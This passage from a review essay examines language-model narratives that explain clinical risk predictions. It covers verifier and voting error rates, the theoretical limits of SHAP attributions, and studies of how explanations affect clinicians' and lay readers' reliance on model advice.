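He and Martens repeated the experiment with the majority vote of all five language models instead of a single extraction model. The number of faulty narratives after revision fell in 19 of the 25 combinations of design and language model, rose in 5 and stayed the same in one. With the simplest design, it fell from 3 to 1 for Claude and from 21 to 7 for Mistral. The total cost with Claude roughly tripled, to €31.80.

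If the models made independent mistakes, voting would work much better than this. Suppose each one misreads a given item with probability *p*. The majority of five is wrong with probability

$$P=\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

If five models each make mistakes independently with probability *p* = 0.05, the majority is wrong with probability about 0.001. But the models tend to misread the same ambiguous sentences. He and Martens found 18 narratives from the Claude systems that the vote still got wrong. In 10, the correct reading lost by three votes to two. In 4, it got one vote, and in the other 4 it got none, which would almost never happen if the mistakes were independent.

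DeepSeek had read 13 of those 18 correctly, but the other models outvoted it. DeepSeek's own systems did worse with voting in four of the five designs. He and Martens therefore suggest leaving weak models out of the vote or having DeepSeek read each narrative several times. A split vote could also be a reason to revise the wording, since a sentence that five language models interpret differently may also confuse doctors.

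### How far to trust the improvement

The fall from 30 faulty narratives to 3 probably overstates what revision would do for typical drafts. He and Martens generated the drafts four times and used the worst set, to leave more room for improvement. Some of the gain may also come from replacing an older narrator with a newer one, because they did not test the new narrator rewriting the drafts without feedback.

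In another of their experiments, revision seemed to help even without a deliberately poor start, which partly answers this objection. When Claude wrote its own drafts and revised them with the code critic, rank accuracy rose from 0.895 to 0.970 and sign accuracy from 0.983 to 0.995. Good drafts matter too, since DeepSeek's own drafts had a rank accuracy of 0.980 before any revision. Its final narratives had only one reported error, which was an extraction mistake.

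A more serious problem is that the evaluator both drives the revision and scores the result. If it misses an error, the narrative leaves the loop and counts as faithful. Each revision also gives an error another chance to slip through. Suppose the evaluator misses a certain error with probability *m* at each reading, and the narrator never corrects it. The probability that the narrative passes at least one of *k* readings is

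$$1-(1-m)^k$$

With *m* = 0.05, this is 5% for one reading, 14% for three and 40% for ten. The true figures should be much lower because real narrators correct most errors. Still, a longer loop can raise the score without improving the text.

In their study, He and Martens left out missed errors because of a test by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues. Most of the faulty narratives in that test contained several errors, but after a revision, a faulty narrative is more likely to have only one error left, which is easier to miss.

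### A loop in which people counted the missed errors

Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, measured missed errors in a similar system. Its verifier is a language model that reads the explanation and the attributions, then accepts or rejects the text by itself. It checks for contradictions, omissions, unsupported causal claims and disagreements with the attributions. If it rejects the text, the narrator receives the reasons and writes another version.

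The researchers used three open-weight models as narrators and verifiers, always pairing a narrator with a different model as verifier. The explanations were about incomes, diamond prices, wine, film reviews and images, so none of the data were clinical. The researchers labelled the narrators' texts by hand as correct or faulty and compared the verifiers' decisions with these labels.

| Narrator | Verifier | Faulty texts accepted | Correct texts rejected |
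|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | Qwen3 30B | 27 of 209 (13%) | 18 of 731 (2%) |
| gpt-oss 20B | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 200 of 209 (96%) | 23 of 731 (3%) |
| Qwen3 30B | gpt-oss 20B | 18 of 188 (10%) | 30 of 271 (11%) |
| Qwen3 30B | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 184 of 188 (98%) | 3 of 271 (1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | gpt-oss 20B | 53 of 234 (23%) | 19 of 486 (4%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | Qwen3 30B | 51 of 234 (22%) | 80 of 486 (16%) |

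These figures come from the counts in the paper's results table. The paper's definitions of false positives and false negatives don't match those counts. The paper also states that the best pair blocked 164 of 209 faulty texts, but the counts give 182.

In the best pair, Qwen3 checked texts written by gpt-oss. Without the check, 22% of the texts would have reached readers with an error. Among the texts Qwen3 accepted, 3.6% had an error. With DeepSeek-R1 as the verifier, 22% of the accepted texts still had an error, so the check would have given readers only false assurance. A developer can't tell these two cases apart by counting how many texts pass.

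Qwen3 scored 100% in a separate test with errors that the researchers had inserted, but it missed 13% to 22% of the errors that narrators made themselves. EviGen's verifier also did much better on inserted errors. Developers should therefore test a checker on real narratives from the narrator they plan to use.

Mermigkis and colleagues also ran the revision loop on 65 faulty texts, and the verifier eventually accepted 63 or 64 of them, depending on the pair. They don't report labelling the revised texts by hand. Some of the accepted texts may still have been faulty, since even the best verifiers accepted at least a tenth of the faulty texts in the main experiment.

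The evaluator by He and Martens may miss fewer errors than these verifiers, because the language model only extracts the claims and code checks them. Testing this would require comparing a random sample of the narratives that passed with their attribution tables. If 100 such narratives contained no errors, then probably fewer than 3% of all passing narratives contain one.

### What to show when a narrative fails

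If the evaluator still reports errors after the last revision, He and Martens's system keeps the narrative anyway. That is fine in an experiment, but a hospital needs a rule for narratives that fail the evaluator's check. The hospital could instead show the plain attribution table, a template or no explanation.

Showing nothing does the most harm when the attributions are odd. Some narrators make more mistakes with odd attributions, so the withheld explanations would disproportionately be for patients like the woman with asthma, whose doctor most needs to see the minus sign. The plain table keeps the sign, but many doctors find it hard to read. A template keeps the sign in ordinary sentences, and Pratama and Tseng recommend templates for regulated settings.

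A template doesn't help if the attributions themselves are faulty, for example because the SHAP values don't add up to the prediction or come from an earlier version of the predictive model. The hospital should then show the score without reasons and tell the doctor that no explanation is available.

Because the hospital can fall back on a template, it can use a stricter check. Rejecting a correct narrative only leaves the reader with less fluent text, whereas releasing a faulty one misinforms her. The hospital could require the outputs of all five extraction models, rather than a majority, to match the table. If each model wrongly flagged 2% of correct narratives, independently of the others, templates would replace about 10% of correct narratives. A faulty narrative would get through only if all five models missed its errors.

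The hospital could also show the template immediately, while the loop runs, and add the narrative if it passes the checks. Mermigkis and colleagues estimate that their system needs five to seven model calls and about three minutes per explanation. That is slow for a system like MedROAD V3, which updates its predictions every five minutes.

Developers should also record the failures. If narratives keep failing because of the sign of asthma's attribution, a doctor or statistician should look into why the predictive model assigns a lower risk to patients with asthma.

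## When an accurate narrative still misdescribes the model

A narrative can match its attribution table perfectly and still be wrong about the predictive model. The table comes from a method with its own assumptions, and the narrator turns its numbers into plain statements such as "age raised the estimate by 7 points". *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* calls attributions "evidence about a model, not a transcript of it", and errors in the attributions carry over into any text based on them.

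### Compared with whom?

A SHAP value measures a difference from the base value, so it depends on the reference population. If a linear model adds half a percentage point of risk for each year of age, the attribution for a 79-year-old, in percentage points, is half the difference between 79 and the average age in the reference set.

| Reference population | Average age | Attribution for age 79 |
|---|---|---|
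| All pneumonia patients | 65 | +7 points |
| Intensive care patients | 72 | +3.5 points |
| Nursing home residents | 85 | −3 points |

Three hospitals could run this model on the same patient and get the same estimate, but tell their doctors three different things about her age because they use different reference sets. All three statements would be correct, but "her age lowered the estimate" will mislead a doctor who doesn't know that the comparison is with nursing home residents. The choice of reference set is often a technical detail, such as the sample of 200 training records used in the credit system with Phi-2.

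### Two kidney markers

Attributions also depend on how the method fills in features it treats as unknown. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the Shapley calculation. The observational version averages the model's output over cases that share the known values. The interventional version, which is the default in the SHAP software, draws the unknown values from the whole reference set regardless of the known values.

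The two versions can disagree when features are correlated. In their review of anaesthesiology models, Wang and colleagues warn that SHAP can divide credit arbitrarily between serum creatinine and eGFR, two measures of kidney function. Laboratories usually calculate eGFR from creatinine, so these measures nearly always agree.

Suppose that half the reference patients have bad values for both markers and half have good values for both. The model uses only creatinine and estimates a risk of 20% if creatinine is bad and 10% if it is good, so the average estimate is 15%. For a patient with bad values, the method has 5 points to divide, the difference between 20% and 15%.

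In the observational version, either marker alone shows that the patient is in the bad half. Whichever marker is added first raises the expected output from 15% to 20%, and the other adds nothing, so each averages +2.5 points. A narrator that writes "her low eGFR raised the estimate by 2.5 points" has copied the table correctly, but the model doesn't use eGFR. The same method could attribute an effect of age to asthma.

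The interventional version correctly gives creatinine +5 and eGFR 0. However, it computes these values by combining one patient's high creatinine with another's normal eGFR, a combination no real patient has. The model has no training data for such combinations, so its output for them could be almost anything.

Suppose a second model gives the same estimates for all real patients, but 40% for high creatinine with a normal eGFR and 10% for normal creatinine with a low eGFR. The expected output is 15% with neither marker known, 30% with creatinine alone, 15% with eGFR alone and 20% with both. Creatinine gets +10 points and eGFR gets −5. A faithful narrator would report that poor kidney function, as measured by eGFR, lowered the estimate. But eGFR's score is negative only because of the model's outputs for combinations that no real patient can have.

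*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes choosing between such versions as a tension between being "true to the model" and being "true to the data". Neither version is reliable in every case. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a film review, "plot is fun but confusing", which a language model classified as negative. The method could misrank "plot" and "but" whether it filled the gaps at random or with words that fit the context.

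Retraining can also change which features a model uses without changing its predictions. Another training run might produce a model that uses only eGFR but gives every real patient the same estimate as the creatinine-only model. The interventional attributions would swap, with eGFR at +5 and creatinine at 0.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Proof-checking software has verified the theorem. In the kidney example, a complete ranking has to put one marker above the other, and a stable one has to keep that order when an equally good model replaces the first. But each model uses a different marker, so the ranking must be unfaithful to one of them. A developer can avoid the contradiction by giving up completeness and reporting the two markers as a tie.

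### Interactions

SHAP divides the effect of an interaction among the features involved. In an invented example, drugs A and B are harmless separately in model C but dangerous together. In model D, each drug adds 4 points of risk whether or not the patient takes the other.

| Drugs taken | Risk in model C | Risk in model D |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| A only | 10% | 14% |
| B only | 10% | 14% |
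| Both | 18% | 18% |

For a patient who takes both drugs, models C and D have the same SHAP values, +4 for drug A and +4 for drug B, when the reference is patients who take neither. But if her doctor removes drug A from the record, the estimate falls by 8 points in model C and by 4 in model D. A narrator with only the attribution table can't distinguish these models, just as a narrator with only the score couldn't distinguish models A and B.

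### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind for all attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness is the additivity rule that SHAP values obey. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect.

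Suppose that someone wants to use an attribution to decide whether the model's output would rise or fall if a feature increased slightly. Sensitivity is the probability of recognising a rising output, specificity is the probability of recognising a falling one, and both refer to the least favourable model. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee doing better than guessing. The same is true of deciding whether the output depends on the feature at all near the patient's value.

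Suppose urea is a model's only input, the average estimate is 10%, and the estimate at 11 mmol/L is 15%. Completeness then requires an attribution of +5 points, whether the risk curve is rising, flat or falling at 11. The slope there can change without changing the attribution if the curve is adjusted elsewhere to keep the average at 10%. A higher urea therefore might not raise the estimate further even though the attribution is positive, and changing a feature with zero attribution can still change the estimate.

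The theorem applies to classes of models flexible enough to include such curves, like neural networks, but not to linear models, for which most methods give the right answer. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found a family of simple curves, described by a single random number, for which the sign of the attribution doesn't match the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

A worst case may be rare in practice, so they also tested neural networks trained on five tabular and three image data sets. They moved one feature at a time up and down by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. Then they tried to predict from the attributions which direction would raise the output and which features had a large effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all experiments. Simpler methods that examine only the model's behaviour near the case, including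 LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but none did well on images.

These experiments didn't include gradient-boosted trees, which most of the clinical systems with narrators use. The result is also consistent with the statement that urea accounts for 5 points of the difference from the average, but it refutes the conclusion readers will naturally draw from that statement, that changing the urea would change the estimate accordingly.

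Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then running the model on altered inputs to answer it. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% sensitivity whether a model responds to small changes in ten features. To get that number, they assume a limit on how steeply the output can change.

### Irrelevant features with high scores

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva criticise SHAP on logical grounds. They look for sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take, and which lose that guarantee if any feature is removed. They count a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one such set.

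*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example with two features whose four combinations are equally common.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the first row, feature 1 guarantees the output of 1.0, and changing feature 2 makes no difference, so only feature 1 is relevant. But feature 1 has a SHAP value of 0 and feature 2 has one of 0.25. Feature 1 gets 0 because revealing it first raises the expected output from the average of 0.75 to 1.0, while revealing it second lowers it from 1.25 to 1.0, and these effects cancel out. A narrator that reported the SHAP values correctly would say that feature 2 raised the score and feature 1 had no effect.

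In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) measured how common such failures are across all 65,534 non-constant functions that turn four yes-or-no features into a yes or a no. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one in at least one case. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the largest score of all.

These percentages count a function as faulty if it fails on any of its 16 possible inputs. If each combination of function and input is counted separately, the rates are about 10% and 0.2%. Both calculations treat every function and input as equally likely, but a model trained on patient data is far from a random function. The results prove that the failure is possible, but a hospital can't use them to estimate how often its own attributions are wrong. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves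 that such functions exist for any number of yes-or-no features, and Létoffé and colleagues describe smooth models with the same problem.

### Replies and repairs

A common defence of SHAP is its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote recent work that acknowledges SHAP's limitations but points to its "demonstrated effectiveness", its role in discoveries published in leading journals, and more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper by May 2025. They reply that popularity can't establish rigour. Wang and colleagues note that attributions in anaesthesiology have begun to agree with established physiology. This agreement is somewhat reassuring about the predictive models, but it is evidence only that the attributions are plausible, because a method that reported what doctors expected would also agree with physiology.

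A defender could also reply that relevance and SHAP values measure different things. In the two-feature example, someone who learned only that feature 2 was 1 would be right to raise their expected score from 0.75 to 1.25, and the SHAP value of 0.25 correctly averages such changes. But "feature 2 raised the score" sounds like a claim about this case, where feature 2 made no difference.

The critics themselves don't want to abandon Shapley values. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025) belong to a line of work that looks for better scores by changing the game that the features play. In the version that Létoffé and colleagues describe, the value of a set of features is

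$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the values of the features in } S \text{ guarantee the prediction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Under this definition, feature 1 in the example scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. Létoffé and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's on ten tabular data sets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top features. They report essentially no correlation, but that claim is too strong because the average overlap ranged from 0.05 to 0.84.

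The corrected scores are hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, which means no known algorithm is fast in all cases. For complex models, the software by Létoffé and colleagues checks the guarantee only on a sample of cases, so the guarantee could fail for a case outside the sample.

A bigger drawback for a narrator is that the scores are never negative, because adding a feature to a set that guarantees the prediction can't undo the guarantee. The scores could show that asthma mattered, but not that it lowered the estimate.

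### When attribution methods disagree

Data scientists often notice these problems when two explanation methods give different reasons for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

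Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four data sets and eight predictive models. They checked whether the methods agreed on the most important features, their order and their signs. For a neural network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement tended to increase with the number of features and the complexity of the model. However, LIME and SHAP agreed well on images when they scored whole regions instead of pixels.

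Two attribution methods can disagree and both be correct. In a linear model that adds half a point of risk per year of age, the slope for age is always positive, but the SHAP value for a 60-year-old is −2.5 points if the average age is 65. The slope gives the effect of one more year, while the SHAP value compares the patient with the average. A narrator that reduces either to "age raised the estimate" or "age lowered the estimate" hides this difference.

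Practitioners have no established way to choose between conflicting explanations. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of them to people with machine learning experience and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the conflict. A hospital that gives its narrator only SHAP values has made this choice for its doctors, who won't see that another method produced a different explanation.

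### From the score to the patient

Even a perfect attribution describes only the model. Consider three claims about a patient who is receiving a drug:

- The drug raised the model's estimate.
- The drug raises her risk of death.
- Stopping the drug would lower her risk.

An attribution can support only the first claim. Suppose that doctors give the drug mainly to severely ill patients, with these invented results:

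| Patients | Number | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill, with the drug | 90 | 27 (30%) |
| Severely ill, without the drug | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| Mildly ill, without the drug | 900 | 45 (5%) |

A model whose only input is whether a patient receives the drug would learn to predict a risk of 30% for those who do and about 5% for those who don't. The average is 7.6%, so the drug's attribution is about +22 points for a patient who receives it. If the severely ill patients with and without the drug are otherwise alike, the drug lowers their risk from 40% to 30%. Stopping the drug would lower the model's estimate to about 5% but raise the patient's risk by 10 points.

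The model is still useful for finding patients in danger, because patients who receive the drug tend to be severely ill. But only a randomised trial, or a careful analysis that accounts for severity, can show what the drug does. The reverse mistake can occur with asthma in the pneumonia data, where intensive care made a dangerous condition look protective.

The third claim can be false even if the second is true. Low blood pressure may itself harm a patient, but a drug that raises it could do more harm through its side effects. Age also raises the risk of death, but no treatment can change it.

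Researchers also make this leap. Wang and colleagues write that SHAP identifies "modifiable intraoperative targets", although they note that no prospective trial has shown that recommendations with explanations improve patients' outcomes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the results. But a value of zero can also mean that two effects cancelled out, as the two-feature example shows.

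A small change in wording can turn a claim about the model into a claim about the patient, as when "low blood pressure raised the estimate" becomes "low blood pressure raised her risk". Both versions have the same feature, rank and sign, so the usual accuracy scores can't distinguish them. Developers can require the narrating model to write "the estimate" and use code to search for phrases such as "raised her risk".

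### Better attributions and more careful wording

A narrative can remove one source of confusion by stating the reference population, which takes only a clause. It can also report correlated features together. In all the kidney examples, the two markers add up to 5 points however the method divides them, so "her kidney markers together raised the estimate by 5 points" is correct in each. The developer has to decide which features belong together, and interactions with features outside the group can still affect the group's total.

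Developers can also test whether a sign is stable. They could recompute one patient's attributions with, say, 20 different samples of reference patients, and let the narrator state a direction only if all 20 agree. The test has to use the same patient each time, because the signs for different patients should differ. For the invented pneumonia patient, the result might be:

> The model's estimate for this patient is 10 points above the average for pneumonia patients admitted to this hospital last year. Age raised it by 7 points, blood urea by 5 and low blood pressure by 3, while asthma lowered it by 4. The effect of her respiratory rate was small, and its direction depended on which patients we compared her with.

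The last sentence is better than leaving out unstable features, because asthma could then disappear from some narratives without the doctor knowing that anything was missing. A stable sign can also be wrong. The sign for eGFR in the second kidney model would stay negative across any number of similar samples, because they would all produce the same impossible patients.

Agreement between methods has the same weakness. SHAP and Integrated Gradients share the properties behind the impossibility theorem, so they can agree even when both are misleading. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the predictive model so that different methods agree more on its predictions. This would spare doctors conflicting explanations, but agreement produced by such training is weaker evidence that the explanations are right.

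To show how a prediction would change if an input were different, the developer can run the model again and report the result, such as "with asthma removed from the record, the estimate would be 25%". This describes the model's behavior without an attribution method. The altered record must still describe a possible patient, and the new estimate doesn't show what would happen to the real patient.

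### Models that need no attribution method

According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin cites the failures of attribution methods to argue that high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable by construction. Examples are a short scoring sheet, a small decision tree, and the additive model that Caruana and colleagues trained on the pneumonia data. A language model that explains such a model's predictions can report the actual calculation.

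The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. Wang and colleagues put the possible loss at 5–10% of a model's ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients, but they also cite several recent anaesthesia studies in which a form of logistic regression matched or nearly matched complex models. A hospital can measure the difference on its own data before it accepts a model that needs a separate explanation.

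Wang and colleagues also describe a compromise in which a complex model makes the prediction and the doctor sees a simpler logistic regression that approximates it. The reasons would again come from a model that didn't make the prediction, and they would be wrong wherever the two models differ, which is most likely for unusual patients.

Even with an interpretable model such as a scoring sheet, two equally accurate versions could assign the points for poor kidney function to different markers, and a minus sign for asthma would still not be causal. However, people could see that sign before the model scored its first patient. The narrator could still copy it incorrectly, so its text would need to be checked against the model's terms, just as it would against an attribution table.

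## Effects on the decisions of clinicians and other readers

A hospital that uses a language model to explain its risk model's predictions presumably hopes that doctors will make better decisions. Most researchers who have shown such explanations to readers asked only for their opinion of the text. Fewer measured whether readers followed the predictions, and fewer still measured whether readers were right more often.

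A narrative that persuades doctors to follow the model more closely will improve their decisions when the model is right and worsen them when it is wrong. Following wrong advice that one would otherwise have rejected is called over-reliance. Researchers can't use ratings of clarity or trust to distinguish over-reliance from sensible use of a good model.

### Opinions of the text

The ratings are mostly favourable. Nine of the 12 cardiologists who read reports from CLARITY-AI told Khalid and colleagues that they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. In *Emotion-Adaptive Large Language Model–Driven Clinical Decision Support*, participants rated the clarity of explanations from a system that narrates SHAP output at 8.09 on average, compared with 6.39 for the baseline system. According to the paper, the narratives helped clinicians grasp the "causal reasoning" behind the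 predictions. But SHAP values contain no causal reasoning, and a reader can find a text clear and still misunderstand the model. The paper also reports that the system reduced misinformation, but it based this on participants' ratings rather than a count of errors.

*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that adding an explanation to a model's output did not significantly change participants' satisfaction, trust or understanding. Participants with less expertise tended to find the tool more helpful, even without an explanation.

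### How far clinicians move towards the advice

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) measured behaviour as well as opinions. In the experiment, 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery made decisions about written cases, saw advice from a decision support system, and then decided again. The advice gave the result alone, the result with SHAP output, or the result with SHAP output and a clinical explanation. Each version had six cases, and the order of the versions varied between participants.

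The experiment measured acceptance by the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{second decision}-\text{first decision}}{\text{advice}-\text{first decision}}$$

Suppose a surgeon first orders 2 units of blood, the system recommends 6, and she changes her order to 5. She has moved three quarters of the way to the recommendation, so the weight of advice is 0.75. It would have been 0 if she had kept her first order and 1 if she had adopted the recommendation.

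| Average score | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| System Usability Scale (0–100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Every score rose with each addition. Since the clinical explanation always appeared with the SHAP output, we can't tell whether it would have worked as well alone. The three versions differed only in how much explanation they contained, so the experiment didn't compare a language model's text with a doctor's, or a faithful explanation with an unfaithful one.

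Trust and acceptance did not always rise together. In the surgical departments, trust rose from 25.1 to 30.9, about as much as elsewhere, but the weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, which could be due to chance. In the emergency departments, the weight of advice nearly doubled, from 0.43 to 0.83.

Senior clinicians were not obviously harder to persuade when they saw an explanation. With the result alone, faculty members moved 0.34 of the way towards the advice and residents moved 0.51. With the clinical explanation, both groups moved 0.73 of the way.

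These scores don't measure whether accepting the advice was right. If the patient in the example needed only 2 units, the surgeon's change from 2 to 5 was a mistake, but the weight of advice is still 0.75. A persuasive explanation would raise the score whether the advice was good or bad.

### Lay people and skin cancer

To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to include cases where the model is wrong. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that included such cases, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.

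In the first, 623 lay people looked at photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma, which is a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, together with predictions from an image classifier that was right about 10 of them and wrong about 2. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of help:

- the prediction and the classifier's confidence, with no further explanation
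- a heat map of the image regions that influenced the classifier
- three similar photographs with the same diagnosis as the prediction
- a short text by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

GPT-4V received the photograph and the predicted diagnosis, with instructions to explain that diagnosis from what was visible. It received no feature attributions, so its explanations were ungrounded rationales, like those in the bone cancer system SHIELD.

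With help, the participants' accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% on average. The table shows the change in percentage points when the classifier was right and when it was wrong.

| Kind of help | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
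| GPT-4V's text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The text had the largest effect, both helpful and harmful, even though the heat map was computed from the classifier and the text was not. The four methods did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but the text did significantly more harm than the plain prediction when the classifier was wrong.

The overall gain depends on how often the classifier is right. If *a* is its accuracy, *g* the gain when it is right and *l* the loss when it is wrong, the average change is

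$$a\,g-(1-a)\,l$$

Compared with the plain prediction, the text adds 4.8 points to the gain when the classifier is right and 6.5 to the loss when it is wrong, so it is better overall only if the classifier is right more than 6.5/(4.8 + 6.5), or about 58%, of the time. The classifier in the experiment was right 83% of the time. If it had been right half the time, people would have done slightly worse with the text than with the plain prediction, assuming they still followed the text to the same extent. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that wrong predictions hurt more than right ones helped, and that the overall result was good because the classifier was very good.

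Deferring to the model more often would have raised the average score further, since someone who copied every prediction would have scored 83%. But all mistakes count equally in an average. Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, which spares people worry and appointments, whereas a patient who accepts a wrong prediction of "harmless" may leave a melanoma untreated.

When the classifier was wrong, participants who read GPT-4V's explanations were also worse than the other participants at matching their confidence to their accuracy. According to Zewe, those who read the explanations were more confident in their wrong answers.

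Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the classifier was right, even low-rated texts raised accuracy by about 12 points more than low-rated heat maps and 9 points more than low-rated sets of similar photographs. People evidently responded to the text without judging its quality very well.

The texts more often applied vague criteria to ambiguous features than described signs that weren't in the photograph, which was rare. For one harmless but irregular mole that the classifier had labelled as melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". This is roughly true of the mole, and such asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma. A lay reader who checked the text against the photograph would have found support for the wrong diagnosis.

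These texts came from a 2024 model, and Xu and colleagues note that their prompt may have made its tone more confident. The prompt instructed GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of and nothing else, so it could not express doubts about the diagnosis. A prompt that asked for evidence for and against the diagnosis might have produced texts that misled fewer people.

### Primary care physicians

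In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a much harder task. They named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, which could show any of 34 skin conditions. The classifier was right about 79% of the time.

Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases. Help from the classifier raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. Accuracy rose most, by about 26 points, when the prediction came without an explanation, and least, by about 18 points, when it came with GPT-4V's text, but this difference could be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy with any of the four methods.

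Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the classifier's mistakes. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced readers may treat it as part of the evidence. This is plausible, but the accuracy figures support it less than they appear to. Physicians were right about only one case in nine without help, so even if wrong predictions had eliminated all their correct answers, their accuracy would have fallen by only about 11 points, assuming the cases the classifier got wrong were as hard as the others. The lay participants started at 70% and could have fallen much further.

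The physicians' caution limited the harm from wrong predictions, but it also led them to ignore many correct ones. If they had entered the classifier's prediction first every time, they would have been right in about 79% of cases instead of about 33%.

The 320 medical students who did the same task relied more on the classifier, whether it was right or wrong, which is better evidence that expertise matters. Xu and colleagues also classed more of the students as "deferential", meaning that they were correct only when the classifier was. On such a hard task, however, this label includes people who rejected a wrong prediction and then made a different mistake.

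One benefit of GPT-4V's text was that the physicians' confidence better matched their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with the text and 0.08 without any help, and the benefit remained when the classifier was wrong. A physician who can tell when she is likely to be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist, so this may be worth as much as a few points of accuracy.

### Whether the advice comes first

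Half of the participants in each experiment made their own diagnosis before they saw the prediction. The others saw the prediction first and reconsidered after it had disappeared. The order made no difference to final accuracy, but more people were deferential when the prediction came first. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, in the group that read GPT-4V's text. With about 19 physicians in each of the eight groups, this amounts to roughly four people, so the result is tentative but worth testing in a larger experiment.

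Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's. This would suit a doctor who asks for a second opinion on a photograph. It is less practical with a system like MedROAD V3, because the doctor may look at the patient only after its alert. She could still assess the patient before opening the narrative if the alert showed only the score.

### Energy forecasts, with language models as the readers

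Unlike GPT-4V's texts, the narratives that Lukassen and colleagues tested were based on feature attributions. They explained a model that forecasts a French household's electricity consumption for the coming week. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote them from the forecast, its SHAP values and other data about the model. In earlier work, language-model judges had given such narratives high quality scores.

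GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 also acted as the readers in this experiment, standing in for non-experts, and no people took part. The models made 2,730 judgements about 60 weeks of data. They always saw the forecast and the features, and in most comparisons the SHAP values too, so the experiment tested what the prose added to the numbers. The table shows how often their judgements were correct.

| Task | Without narrative | With narrative |
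|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in the placebo experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when a feature changes | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five other weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows is statistically significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that narratives are useless. In the first task, for example, the narrative could have reduced the odds of a correct answer by half or raised them by nearly 50%.

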